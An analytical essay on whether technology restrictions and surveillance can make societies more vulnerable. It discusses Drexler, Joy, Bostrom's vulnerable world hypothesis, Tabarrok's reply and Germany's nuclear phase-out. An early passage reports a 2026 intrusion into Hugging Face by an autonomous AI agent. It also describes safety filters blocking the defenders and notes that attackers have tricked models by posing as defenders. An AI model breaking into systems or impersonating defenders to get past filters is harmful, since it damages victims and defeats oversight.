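# Can restricting or surveilling technology make a society more vulnerable?

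## The claim, its origins and the ways it could be true

Governments and companies restrict certain technologies, and monitor people, communications or materials, to prevent serious harm. Examples include export controls, research moratoria and wiretapping programmes. One line of criticism, which goes back at least to the 1980s, holds that such measures can leave a society less protected than it would have been without them. A ban may hold back the people who build defences, or a monitoring system may itself become a target for attackers. This criticism is distinct from the more familiar complaint that security measures are expensive or reduce liberty.

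An incident in July 2026 illustrates the claim on a small scale. An autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to use leading commercial AI models (identified by Fortune, 2026, as Anthropic's Opus and Fable) to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The attacker, in the company's words, "was bound by no usage policy", but the providers' safety filters blocked the staff's requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and did in hours what would usually take days.

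Here a restriction plainly hampered a defender. It is harder to say whether it made anyone less safe overall. The disclosure gives no figure for the time lost to the refusals, and Hugging Face could not know how many attackers the same filters had blocked elsewhere. The company added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

A restriction is a rule that bans, limits or delays the development, sale, study or use of a technology. A legislature may impose it or, as in this case, a private company. Surveillance is systematic monitoring, and its consequences differ greatly depending on whether inspectors are tracking uranium shipments or agencies are recording citizens' telephone calls. Vulnerability is how likely a society is to suffer serious harm, and how severe that harm would be, given the threats it faces. It can rise while the threats stay the same if defences decay.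 Lodge (2009), writing on the public management of risk, makes the related point that managers must attend to weaknesses that arise in day-to-day practice as well as to direct threats. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a harm, recover and adapt, whatever the harm's source.

### From Drexler to the dispute over relinquishment

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made an early version of the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced many readers to molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of materials and machines atom by atom. He warned that self-replicating machines might out-compete living things and spread too fast to stop, but he still thought it dangerous for open societies to suppress the research. Other countries would continue the work, he argued, and a society that had stopped would lack the knowledge to defend itself against the results. He proposed,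 among other measures, defensive nanomachines that would serve as a kind of immune system for the biosphere.

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, reached a similar position by studying ordinary safety regulation. He defended his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" in a letter headed *Trial Without Error* (1979), days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind" (quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*), which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. For Wildavsky, resilience means learning from error how to bounce back in better shape.

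Wildavsky preferred resilience because a central authority can prevent only the dangers it foresees, whereas a society with general means of recovery, such as money and spare capacity, has some chance against dangers that nobody foresaw. A society that permits fewer trials has fewer mistakes to learn from, and more of its errors stay uncorrected. He also observed that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to people who have no practice in handling it.

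The argument has a limit, which he partly conceded when he allowed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Trial and error works only if somebody survives to learn from the error, so it can't be relied on for a technology whose first serious accident might kill everyone. Similar possibilities motivate Nick Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that continued invention will make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

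Bill Joy (2000), co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, believed that several technologies were already heading that way. His article in *Wired* magazine singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves, and because companies with strong commercial motives had replaced state laboratories as the developers. A nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, which somebody has to mine and refine, whereas a replicator's design is information that anyone who has it can copy freely. Joy rejected Drexler's shield because defensive replicators might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also doubted that shields against any of the three technologies would be ready in time.

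The remaining option was relinquishment, by which Joy meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions. According to Joy, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to duplicate, so a country that creates them ends up equipping rogue states and terrorists. By this reasoning, the research itself would have made the country more vulnerable. Joy admitted that relinquishment would require verification on an unprecedented scale, at physical sites and in cyberspace, and that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy.

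Two replies from the same year argued that giving up technologies could make societies less safe. Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, which favoured using technology to enhance human beings, wrote in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that worldwide relinquishment had practically no chance of happening. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, "disarming the responsible" while leaving powerful abilities with people of hatred and authoritarian ambition. He argued that open societies should instead speed up and concentrate on protections, a position close to what later writers call differential technological development (slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones). In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that abandoning broad fields of technology would push them underground, beyond the reach of ethics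 or regulation, where terrorists, for example, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

Kurzweil's view was closer to Joy's than this suggests. He accepted that the dangers were real and said they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment. He endorsed a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists build nothing able to replicate in a natural environment. He also endorsed a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which replicators must get their instructions from a central secure server, and he expected computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement to be necessary. Max More agreed that such narrow rules could reduce accidents, but only among those willing to follow them.

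Much of the exchange is assertion. More's historical example is the spread of nuclear weapons, which shows that control was imperfect but not how many more states would have built the bomb without it. Kurzweil relies on the computer virus. He puts the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers and networks, and credits the defences developed in response. To the objection that computer viruses are not lethal, he replies that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. That may be so, but an intense response can still come too late, and deaths cannot be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

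The answer seems to depend on two questions of fact, and it may differ between technologies. The first is whether the technology helps defenders more than attackers. Joy denied this for replicators, while More largely assumed it. The second is whether dangerous actors can continue the work after law-abiding laboratories stop. A ban in a few countries may end a project everywhere if it needs a large industrial base and a handful of suppliers, but More's worry is much stronger if a small group can do the work with ordinary equipment. There are also many options between abandonment and free development, and Hughes (2007), in a later answer to Joy, proposed one of them, a global regulatory regime.

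### Six mechanisms

More's phrase about disarmament combines two effects that can occur separately, and surveillance adds others that the exchange of 2000 barely covered. A protective measure could raise vulnerability in at least six ways.

Selective compliance is the tendency of careful actors to obey a rule while dangerous ones ignore it. A national ban on research stops the country's universities from doing it, but not a foreign weapons programme or a criminal group. The effect is weaker where the dangerous actors depend on suppliers who obey the rule.

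A restriction may remove defences along with the threat, even if everyone complies. A vaccine developer needs the virus, and Hugging Face's analysts needed a model that would read attack code. If nobody can use such material, everyone is less prepared for a natural outbreak or for someone who later breaks the rules.

A measure creates new points of attack when it requires equipment, keys or records that did not exist before. Anyone who steals the credentials for a police access route can also use it. Merkle's server would have been a single point of failure, meaning that its failure or capture would have brought down the whole system.

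Hostile people can gain a government's powers without a break-in. A government may compile a register of its citizens for good reasons, then lose an election or a war, and its successor inherits the files. The first government's intentions then do little to protect the people on the register.

Damage to trust is slower and harder to trace. Laboratories, companies and police forces rely on people to report accidents and suspicious behaviour, and people who expect punishment or see the authorities as a threat have reason to keep quiet. Authorities that monitor more may therefore learn of fewer problems.

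When a rule delays something safer than what people use now, the older dangers remain. Kurzweil and More both made this point about disease. Cancelling bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technique would leave cancer patients sick.

The mechanisms call for different remedies. A treaty with more members reduces selective compliance but does nothing about a stolen key. A lawful alternative that people want also reduces selective compliance. *Unbounding the Future*, a later book that Drexler co-wrote, suggests that if regulators approve safe products of nanotechnology and manufacturers sell them cheaply, popular demand gives nobody a reason to break the safety rules. A short retention period for records limits what a hostile successor inherits, but it would not have helped Hugging Face.

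### The test of net effect

A measure can do harm through any of these mechanisms and still be worth having. For example, a lock may occasionally keep out the fire brigade but also keep out many burglars. Wildavsky's minimum test for safety regulation, as reported in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, is that rules should save more people than they kill. The institute, an advocacy body that opposes much regulation, adds that many of the more expensive American rules fail this test. One can accept the test without accepting that claim, though the test needs more detail.

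Let H₁ be the expected harm with the measure in force, and H₀ the expected harm in the likely world without it. The net effect is H₀ − H₁, which equals the harm the measure prevents minus the harm it causes, so a positive figure means the society is safer. The likely world without the measure would usually still have some controls. If a legislature had rejected a ban, it might have passed a licensing scheme, companies might have adopted their own rules, or the next accident might have led to a harsher law. Critics overstate the harm of a flawed measure when they compare it with an ideal alternative, and supporters overstate its benefit when they compare it with having no controls at all.

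A measure that lowers a society's total risk can also shift risk onto one group. Suppose a monitoring programme slightly lowers everyone's risk from terrorism but exposes one minority to persecution under a future government. The total risk might fall, but the minority would still have a serious complaint, so an assessment has to cover who bears the harm as well as how large it is.

When a measure fails, the fault may lie in the idea or in its execution, and reactions to the Hugging Face incident divide along this line. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue says that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, whereas Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, wants AI companies to replace uniform refusal with controlled access. OpenAI did admit Hugging Face to its trusted access programme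 after the attack. If vetting of that kind can give the next victim access in time, the fault lay in execution. But CNA also reports that attackers have tricked models by posing as defenders, so part of the problem may lie in any filter that has to judge a request by its content. Supporters of any failed measure can blame its execution. That defence is most credible when somebody has already built the better version, or can at least name the existing institution that would run it.

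H₀ is hard to estimate because nobody observes it. Suppose that a disaster would kill a million people, that a ban lowers its yearly probability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and that the ban's side effects kill 2,000 people a year. The ban prevents 10,000 expected deaths a year, far more than it causes, so it is clearly worth having. The chance of no disaster over ten years is about 90 per cent with the ban (0.99¹⁰) and about 82 per cent without it (0.98¹⁰). Most likely, then, no disaster occurs, and people will see 20,000 deaths from the ban and none that it prevented. A decade without a disaster is also weak evidence for the ban, because it is only about 1.1 times as probable with the ban as without it.

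Joy's proposal is a real example. He thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, the machines that would make self-replication possible, was quite likely within twenty years. Governments did not adopt relinquishment, and no runaway replicator has appeared. Had they adopted it in 2000, its supporters could now cite the same quarter of a century without one as evidence that it worked.

For rare disasters, therefore, the record of what happened is weak evidence. Better evidence has to come from near misses, comparable countries that chose differently, and documents that show what an adversary was planning and why he gave up. Famous failures are a poor substitute because they are easier to find than successes. A register that falls to an enemy leaves victims and archives, and a broken security system leads to an official inquiry, but an attack abandoned at the planning stage may leave no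 record. A collection of failures can show that a mechanism is real and how it works, but not what proportion of measures backfire.

The bias sometimes works against the critics. Patients who die because a rule delayed a treatment seldom know of the rule, and researchers who leave a restricted field don't publish accounts of the defences they would have built. Security agencies, which have budgets to protect, often claim successes but keep the details secret.

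## Bostrom's case for universal surveillance and the reply that it would add to the danger

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, extended the question from the three technologies that Joy and his critics debated to inventions that nobody can name yet. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful, or mixed). A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

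The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", a bomb would have needed no uranium or plutonium, only a current sent through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Bostrom doubts that any government could have kept this secret. If it had closed the university physics departments, the dismissed researchers would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After the first few cities had been destroyed, the authorities might have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some.

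A weapon can be harder to make than this and still be a black ball if it does more damage. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If the same team could use that year to make a germ that kills billions, a single success would be enough, and civilization would probably fall within a few years.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is the present world order, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from secretly breaking the law, and no institution can reliably settle global problems when states' vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people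 would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Ordinary deterrence fails against what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would attack whatever the consequences for themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon if it were easy to make. In a population of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people, and even certain arrest would not deter them. Controlling materials works for uranium but not for something as common as glass. Bostrom favours differential technological development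 where it is possible, but it only delays the danger if no adequate defence is ever developed. He concludes that, for weapons of this kind, the police would have to intercept attackers while they were still preparing.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what this might take with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a name Bostrom says is intentionally Orwellian, round the neck. It has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the AI passes the feed to an officer at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. Wearers may remove the tag only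 in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both human supervisors and AI systems watch the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. At today's population, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He assumes the $140 price and doesn't estimate the cost of the tags, the computing or the officers. At that price, he argues, the system would plausibly pay for itself through savings on ordinary policing, courts and prisons, if it worked as described.

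In 2019 Bostrom thought that a state making full use of existing technology could already guard against a considerable share of the dangers from easily made weapons. The recording part of his system is closer to being practical now. Billions of people carry a phone with a camera, a microphone and a location sensor, and as of 2026 AI models that transcribe speech and describe video are ordinary commercial products. Judging what a recording means is harder. The filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators only had to classify text, in a field that AI companies know well. Monitoring a freedom tag's recordings would require distinguishing a chemist making a medicine from one making a poison.

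Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose it finds all 8,000 members of the apocalyptic residual in a year and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 8 million innocent people, a thousand for every real attacker. Bostrom imagines that after losing a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000 over a whole year of recordings. Present technology is therefore much closer to universal recording than to reliable prevention, and a government that wants to track its opponents needs only the recording.

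### What Bostrom claims and what he concedes

Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and his description of the Panopticon is not a recommendation. He suggests that it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of key biological materials and equipment.

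In his summary for policymakers, Bostrom states more emphatically that a general capacity to deal with easily used black balls would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In some scenarios, this surveillance would have to be in place before the invention exists. He argues that building such a system would take years, whereas a blogger might explain tomorrow how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. He therefore suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. They would also need some authority above them, because a single state that refused to watch its citizens would leave everyone exposed if one release of a germ could kill billions.

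Bostrom concedes several of the dangers his critics stress. A surveillance system on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch it on. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, there might be no independent state left to show that people could live better under other arrangements. Stronger control at home might also worsen conflict between states, because the bloodiest wars have relied on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. In an endnote, he allows that better policing or global governance could raise civilization's total vulnerability to a black ball, for instance if improving one made the other less likely.

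Bostrom's main reply on totalitarianism is that a careful project might reduce the risk. If a government begins in calm times and builds in safeguards, such as a rule that several independent bodies must consent before anyone can use the system, it may pre-empt a cruder project that would otherwise start in a panic. This is reasonable, but it assumes that someone would otherwise build the cruder system and that later governments would keep the safeguards. Bostrom gives no evidence for either assumption, and he admits that even an uncorrupted system might inspire imitations elsewhere that lack democratic safeguards.

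### Tabarrok's reply

Bostrom says almost nothing about the size of these dangers. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, discussed them in 2022 and argued that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. He deliberately left out privacy and liberty, because people who worry about human extinction tend to think it outweighs everything else.

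Tabarrok argues that a world state can prevent dangerous inventions for centuries only if it stays in power for centuries, so even a well-meaning one has reason to crush its opponents. He draws on instrumental convergence, the idea from AI safety that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as power. He expects at least 15 per cent of the world's people to resent the system strongly, and killing them all would be enough to meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

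The state would also have reason to hold back harmless technology. New industries make new people rich, and those people want political influence, as merchants did in feudal Europe. A government that feared them might suppress their inventions, including vaccines or protective equipment that could have made a black ball harmless. Tabarrok separately argues that fast progress is safer because it finds such antidotes sooner. The state would also develop dangerous technology of its own, and Tabarrok thinks it would end up searching the urn for black balls. It would need powerful AI to watch everybody and weapons to subdue countries that resisted, and Bostrom himself mentions that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal.

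Finally, he argues that nothing would keep such a state pursuing its purpose. Existing governments subsidize fossil fuels and farming despite the damage, because small organized groups benefit. A world state could spread the cost of such favours over billions more people. If a single religion, race or oligarchy captured it, the rulers could preside over enormous numbers of deaths and still benefit overall.

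The point about loyalty is the strongest of these, because it requires only that somebody with narrow aims eventually wins control. The claim about antidotes is weaker, because rulers can catch diseases too and so have a strong motive to develop vaccines, though perhaps not to share them. The claim about weapons is also uncertain. A world state would have no foreign rival to race against, but it might still fear rebellion, and Tabarrok rightly observes that some of the deadliest wars have been civil wars.

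Tabarrok's historical evidence is mass deaths caused by states. He says that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, that the Thirty Years' War killed nearly half the people of the Holy Roman Empire, that the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodians, and that communist China and the Soviet Union together killed more than 100 million people. As he acknowledges, none of these reaches Bostrom's 15 per cent of the world. The Mongol conquests and much of the Thirty Years' War were also wars between separate powers, which a world government is supposed to prevent. Many of the Cambodian dead starved or fell ill rather than being executed. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University and a critic of these regimes, puts the civilian dead of all the twentieth century's totalitarian governments,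 including Germany's, at over 100 million, so Tabarrok's figure for two of them is probably too high.

Caplan also explains the killing differently from Tabarrok. He argues in *The totalitarian threat* that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to keep these governments in power, and that its main function was to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. If so, a world state that merely wanted to survive might kill far fewer people than Tabarrok fears. One of Tabarrok's readers similarly argued that rulers with very powerful AI would not need to execute dissenters, who could not threaten them. But Caplan's account makes the rulers' beliefs matter more, which supports Tabarrok's point about loyalty.

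Death tolls as a share of a country's population are more troubling than the world totals. Cambodia lost perhaps a fifth of its people in less than four years, and the killing stopped only when Vietnam invaded. Under a world government, there would be no neighbour to intervene. But Tabarrok has picked some of the worst cases in history, which show how much harm an unchecked state can do but not how likely that harm is.

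### Did he answer Bostrom?

Commenters on Tabarrok's essay objected that he had treated Bostrom's analysis as a plan. Bostrom never calls surveillance a universal antidote, and says mass surveillance would be required only for particular kinds of black ball. Tabarrok admitted some of his wording was sloppy, but pointed to the emphatic policy summary and stood by his main claim that the Panopticon would do more harm than good even if preventing catastrophe were the only thing that mattered.

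Tabarrok had also written that good vaccines or masks would deal with a dangerous germ without any surveillance. A commenter replied that such a germ would not then be a black ball, since a black ball devastates civilization by default. This is correct, but it makes Bostrom's conclusion depend heavily on how a black ball is defined. A government needs to know whether a given danger really has no technical remedy, and it seldom will when it has to decide.

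The most useful objection was that surveillance could be temporary or limited to certain activities. Risk may be unusually high for a period and then decline, so a society might accept intensive monitoring for some decades without wanting it permanently. Tabarrok answered that this works only if citizens can reliably take the powers back, and he had seen no design that would let them. His answer is fair for a world state but weaker against inspections of laboratories or uranium plants, which a parliament can end by repealing a law. Tabarrok also allows that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could do some good.

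### Governments without rivals

Tabarrok treats the system as a single world state. Bostrom does not require one, since several states might cooperate. But he says that, considering his hypothesis alone, one dominant superpower would theoretically be enough. The value of competition between governments therefore matters to both sides. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a world government could become totalitarian and that people it harmed could not "vote with their feet" by moving to another country.

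But competition also carries dangers. Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that rivalry can push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks happened with the rise of agriculture. He thinks world government, strong cooperation between states, or technology that strongly favours defenders could in principle stop this. The last two would preserve independent governments, though neither is easy to bring about.

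The economist Robin Hanson objects to how Bostrom frames the question. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he says that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms. He worries that improbable extreme cases make bad policy, just as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law. He also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous, because he has seen no data series that shows such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. This doubt is relevant to how probable a black ball is, but it can't settle that, because one discovery could break a flat trend, as easy nukes would have done.

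Caplan has tried to estimate the danger of lasting totalitarianism. In extracts from his chapter at Econlib (2005), he asks whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Succession is central to his answer, because the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao. Neighbouring countries also weaken such regimes by letting people see that life is better elsewhere. A world government would have no such neighbours. Better surveillance, or technology that prolonged a ruler's life, might remove the other weaknesses.

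Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, though he admits that this involves guesswork. When he quoted the figure at Econlib (2008), he added that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for this greater threat. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, considers the probability much lower. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance and social change. No past regime has come close to doing all this. A world authority running a Panopticon would already have met some of these conditions, so the record of past regimes may be a poor guide to the dangers of such an authority.

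### Would surveillance create more attackers?

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who edited the book containing Caplan's chapter with Bostrom as co-editor, thinks that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people in this group. Gradually expanding surveillance could start a vicious circle, in which oppression creates would-be destroyers and their existence justifies more surveillance. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

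A novel can make it imaginable that surveillance radicalizes people, but it can't show how often this happens, and Ćirković presents no data on how many people surveillance has radicalized. He doesn't rule out the Panopticon, since he accepts that something like it might be necessary in a sufficiently unlucky world. He would first try to identify which technologies are dangerous and to draw radicalized people away from violence.

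If Bostrom's own figures are right, the effect would probably have to be large to matter. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how destructive such a weapon will be, so he treats it as about equally likely that one person could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastation might therefore take hundreds of attackers or only one. Halving the number of attackers would save civilization only if the full number were enough to devastate it and half were not.

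The same assumption gives a rough idea of how much radicalization would cancel the benefit of surveillance. If each halving of the number of would-be destroyers removes 5 to 10 per cent of the original risk, each doubling should add about as much. If surveillance had removed half the risk, the number would have to double five to ten times, growing by a factor of about 30 to 1,000, to return the risk to its original level. Ordinary resentment seems unlikely to cause that much growth. But the calculation leaves out people inside the system, and one radicalized officer at a monitoring station could do more damage than many people outside it.

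Bostrom's assumption also limits what partial surveillance can achieve. Catching half of all attackers in effect halves their number, which removes only 5 to 10 per cent of the risk. To remove half the risk, a system would have to catch between about 97 and 99.9 per cent of them. Bostrom therefore calls for extremely reliable policing. A partly built Panopticon could bring most of the danger of abuse and little of the protection. Narrower monitoring can work better while a weapon still requires rare skills or equipment, because inspectors then have few people to watch.

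### A break-even calculation

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the risk of devastation from a black ball over some long period is 10 per cent, and that universal surveillance would halve it. Surveillance would still increase the total risk if it added more than 5 percentage points of comparable risk, for example from a tyranny that kills on the same scale. If it added 3 points, the total would fall to 8 per cent.

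The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If the black-ball risk is only 1 per cent, the system can add no more than half a point of new risk. If the black-ball risk is 10 per cent but the system catches only half of the attackers, then by Bostrom's estimate it reduces that risk by between half a point and one point. Calling the two outcomes "comparable" is also a moral judgement. Someone who thinks a permanent tyranny is twice as bad as the devastation it replaced would accept only 2.5 points of added risk in the original example.

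The calculation should count only the risk that surveillance would add to what already exists. Caplan's 5 per cent is his estimate of the chance of lasting world totalitarianism from all causes, so it is the wrong figure to use here, even though it happens to match the break-even point. If Bostrom is right that a careful system would pre-empt a worse one, the added risk could be small or even negative. Tabarrok's argument implies that it would be large. Nobody has measured it, but there is no tested way to dismantle such a system, which is a good reason to suspect that the added risk is not small.

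Limited monitoring is easier to justify than universal surveillance. Background checks in laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs would be worth having even if they removed only half a percentage point of risk, as long as they added less than that, and it is hard to see how a dictator could use them to rule the world.

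## Nuclear power closures and whether slower technology is safer

Nuclear power closures provide data on the effects of restricting a technology, whereas nobody can yet check Bostrom's and Tabarrok's estimates against events, because neither a black ball nor a world government has appeared. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Germany and Japan shut down working reactors to protect the public. Economists have since estimated how many people died because of what replaced the reactors.

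### Germany after Fukushima

Before 2011, nuclear plants produced about a quarter of Germany's electricity. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had arranged for them all to close by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government later postponed the last closure into the 2030s. Within weeks of the Fukushima accident, an estimated 250,000 people joined protests and the government took eight older reactors offline. By May 2011 it had decided to close those eight permanently and restore the 2022 deadline. Two more reactors closed, one in 2015 and one in 2017.

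Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used these ten closures to estimate what abandoning nuclear power costs. Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017 and coal became cheaper, so comparing the years before and after would not have isolated the effect of the closures. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants, and used it to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. From the difference, they estimated the extra pollution the closures caused, and from that the extra deaths.

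Researchers found that coal-fired plants and net imports replaced most of the electricity lost in Germany's nuclear phaseout. Local air pollution rose by around 12 per cent, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The total cost was about $12 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the 1,100 deaths, which implies a value of roughly $8 million per life.

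Those figures come from a working paper. In the version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* (Jarvis et al., 2022), the cost is €3 to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The earlier figure, about €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates, is above that entire range. The total could be lower because the published version estimates fewer deaths or places a lower value on each one. The figure of 1,100 deaths, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) and other commentators repeated, is therefore best treated as a first estimate.

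Nobody counted these deaths individually. *Burden of disease in Germany attributed to ambient particulate matter pollution* attributes 27,040 German deaths in 2019 to fine particles in the air. An extra 1,100 would be about 4 per cent of that, too few to stand out in national death statistics. The researchers estimated the increase by calculating from electricity to smoke to illness, and an error at any step affects the result. Hourly output for individual plants was available only from 2015, so they had to infer how each plant behaved in the first years after the closures. They also used readings from air-quality monitors, which gave a somewhat smaller increase in deaths, according to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group usually sympathetic to industry.

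### Did renewable energy fill the gap?

German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while Germany's net exports of electricity rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours. A defender of the phase-out could cite these figures to question whether coal and imports replaced the reactors.

Jarvis and his co-authors compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running while wind and solar power grew as they did. In that case, the new wind and solar plants would have displaced coal, so coal use would have fallen instead of staying level, and Germany would have exported even more electricity.

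The published cost of the phase-out is too high if Germany would have built less wind and solar power without it. The phase-out and the renewable subsidies were both part of the *Energiewende*, Germany's programme for transforming its energy system, and the promise to close reactors may have helped win votes for the subsidies. If the subsidies would have passed anyway, the estimate doesn't need this correction. A model of hourly electricity production can't show whether they would have passed, because that depended on politics.

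A country can avoid most of the harm by building the replacement before it closes the reactors. A study by Freese and colleagues, described in OrthoAtlanta's *Shutting down nuclear plants could cost thousands of US lives*, estimated that closing the country's reactors would cause 260 extra pollution deaths over a year if the renewable capacity expected by 2030 were already in place, and thousands if it were not. The survey of German research in *Nuclear phase-out* cites Renn and Marshall's warning that closing reactors before there is enough renewable power may increase carbon emissions.

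Some estimates of the German harm are much larger. WePlanet (2026), a campaign group that supports nuclear power, attributes 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the closures since 2011. Its figures are probably too high, because it assumes that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, replaced nearly all the lost output, which conflicts with the finding that imports filled much of the gap. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also find an increase in avoidable carbon emissions. There is much less uncertainty about whether the closures caused harm than about how much they caused.

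### The accidents that did not happen

Closing a reactor also removes its risk of an accident and stops it from producing new waste. ACSH cites published estimates of these two benefits that range from $1.12 to $4.50 per megawatt-hour, or roughly $200 million a year for the German closures. That is far below even the lowest estimate of the cost. Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

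A rough calculation supports them. The world has had about 400 reactors for some 40 years, and in that time two accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, released very large amounts of radioactive material. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident about every 800 years. A cost of €3 billion a year would be justified only if that accident did €2.4 trillion of damage. A cost of €8 billion a year would require €6.4 trillion of damage, nearly twice Germany's annual output at the time.

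Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and the true rate for German reactors could be several times higher or lower. An accident near a large city might also cost far more than Fukushima did. But the cost estimate would still hold if either the probability or the damage were off by a factor of several, unless both were wrong in the same direction.

In a 2015 survey, more than 81 per cent of German residents still favoured the phase-out. Jarvis and his co-authors suggest that people overestimate how likely and deadly nuclear accidents are, and pay less attention to air pollution. That is plausible, though some people may have understood the figures and still preferred many scattered deaths to a small chance of losing a whole region. The victims of coal smoke are also hard to identify, so a government could choose a phase-out without anyone being able to name a person who died because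 of it.

The reactor closures also left Germany with less spare capacity during the gas crisis of 2022. Wildavsky used "resilience" to mean spare capacity of this kind. Germany had bought more than half of its imported gas from Russia, which cut deliveries after invading Ukraine. Three German reactors had closed weeks before the invasion. The government brought coal plants back from reserve and let the last three reactors run until April 2023, a few months past their deadline.

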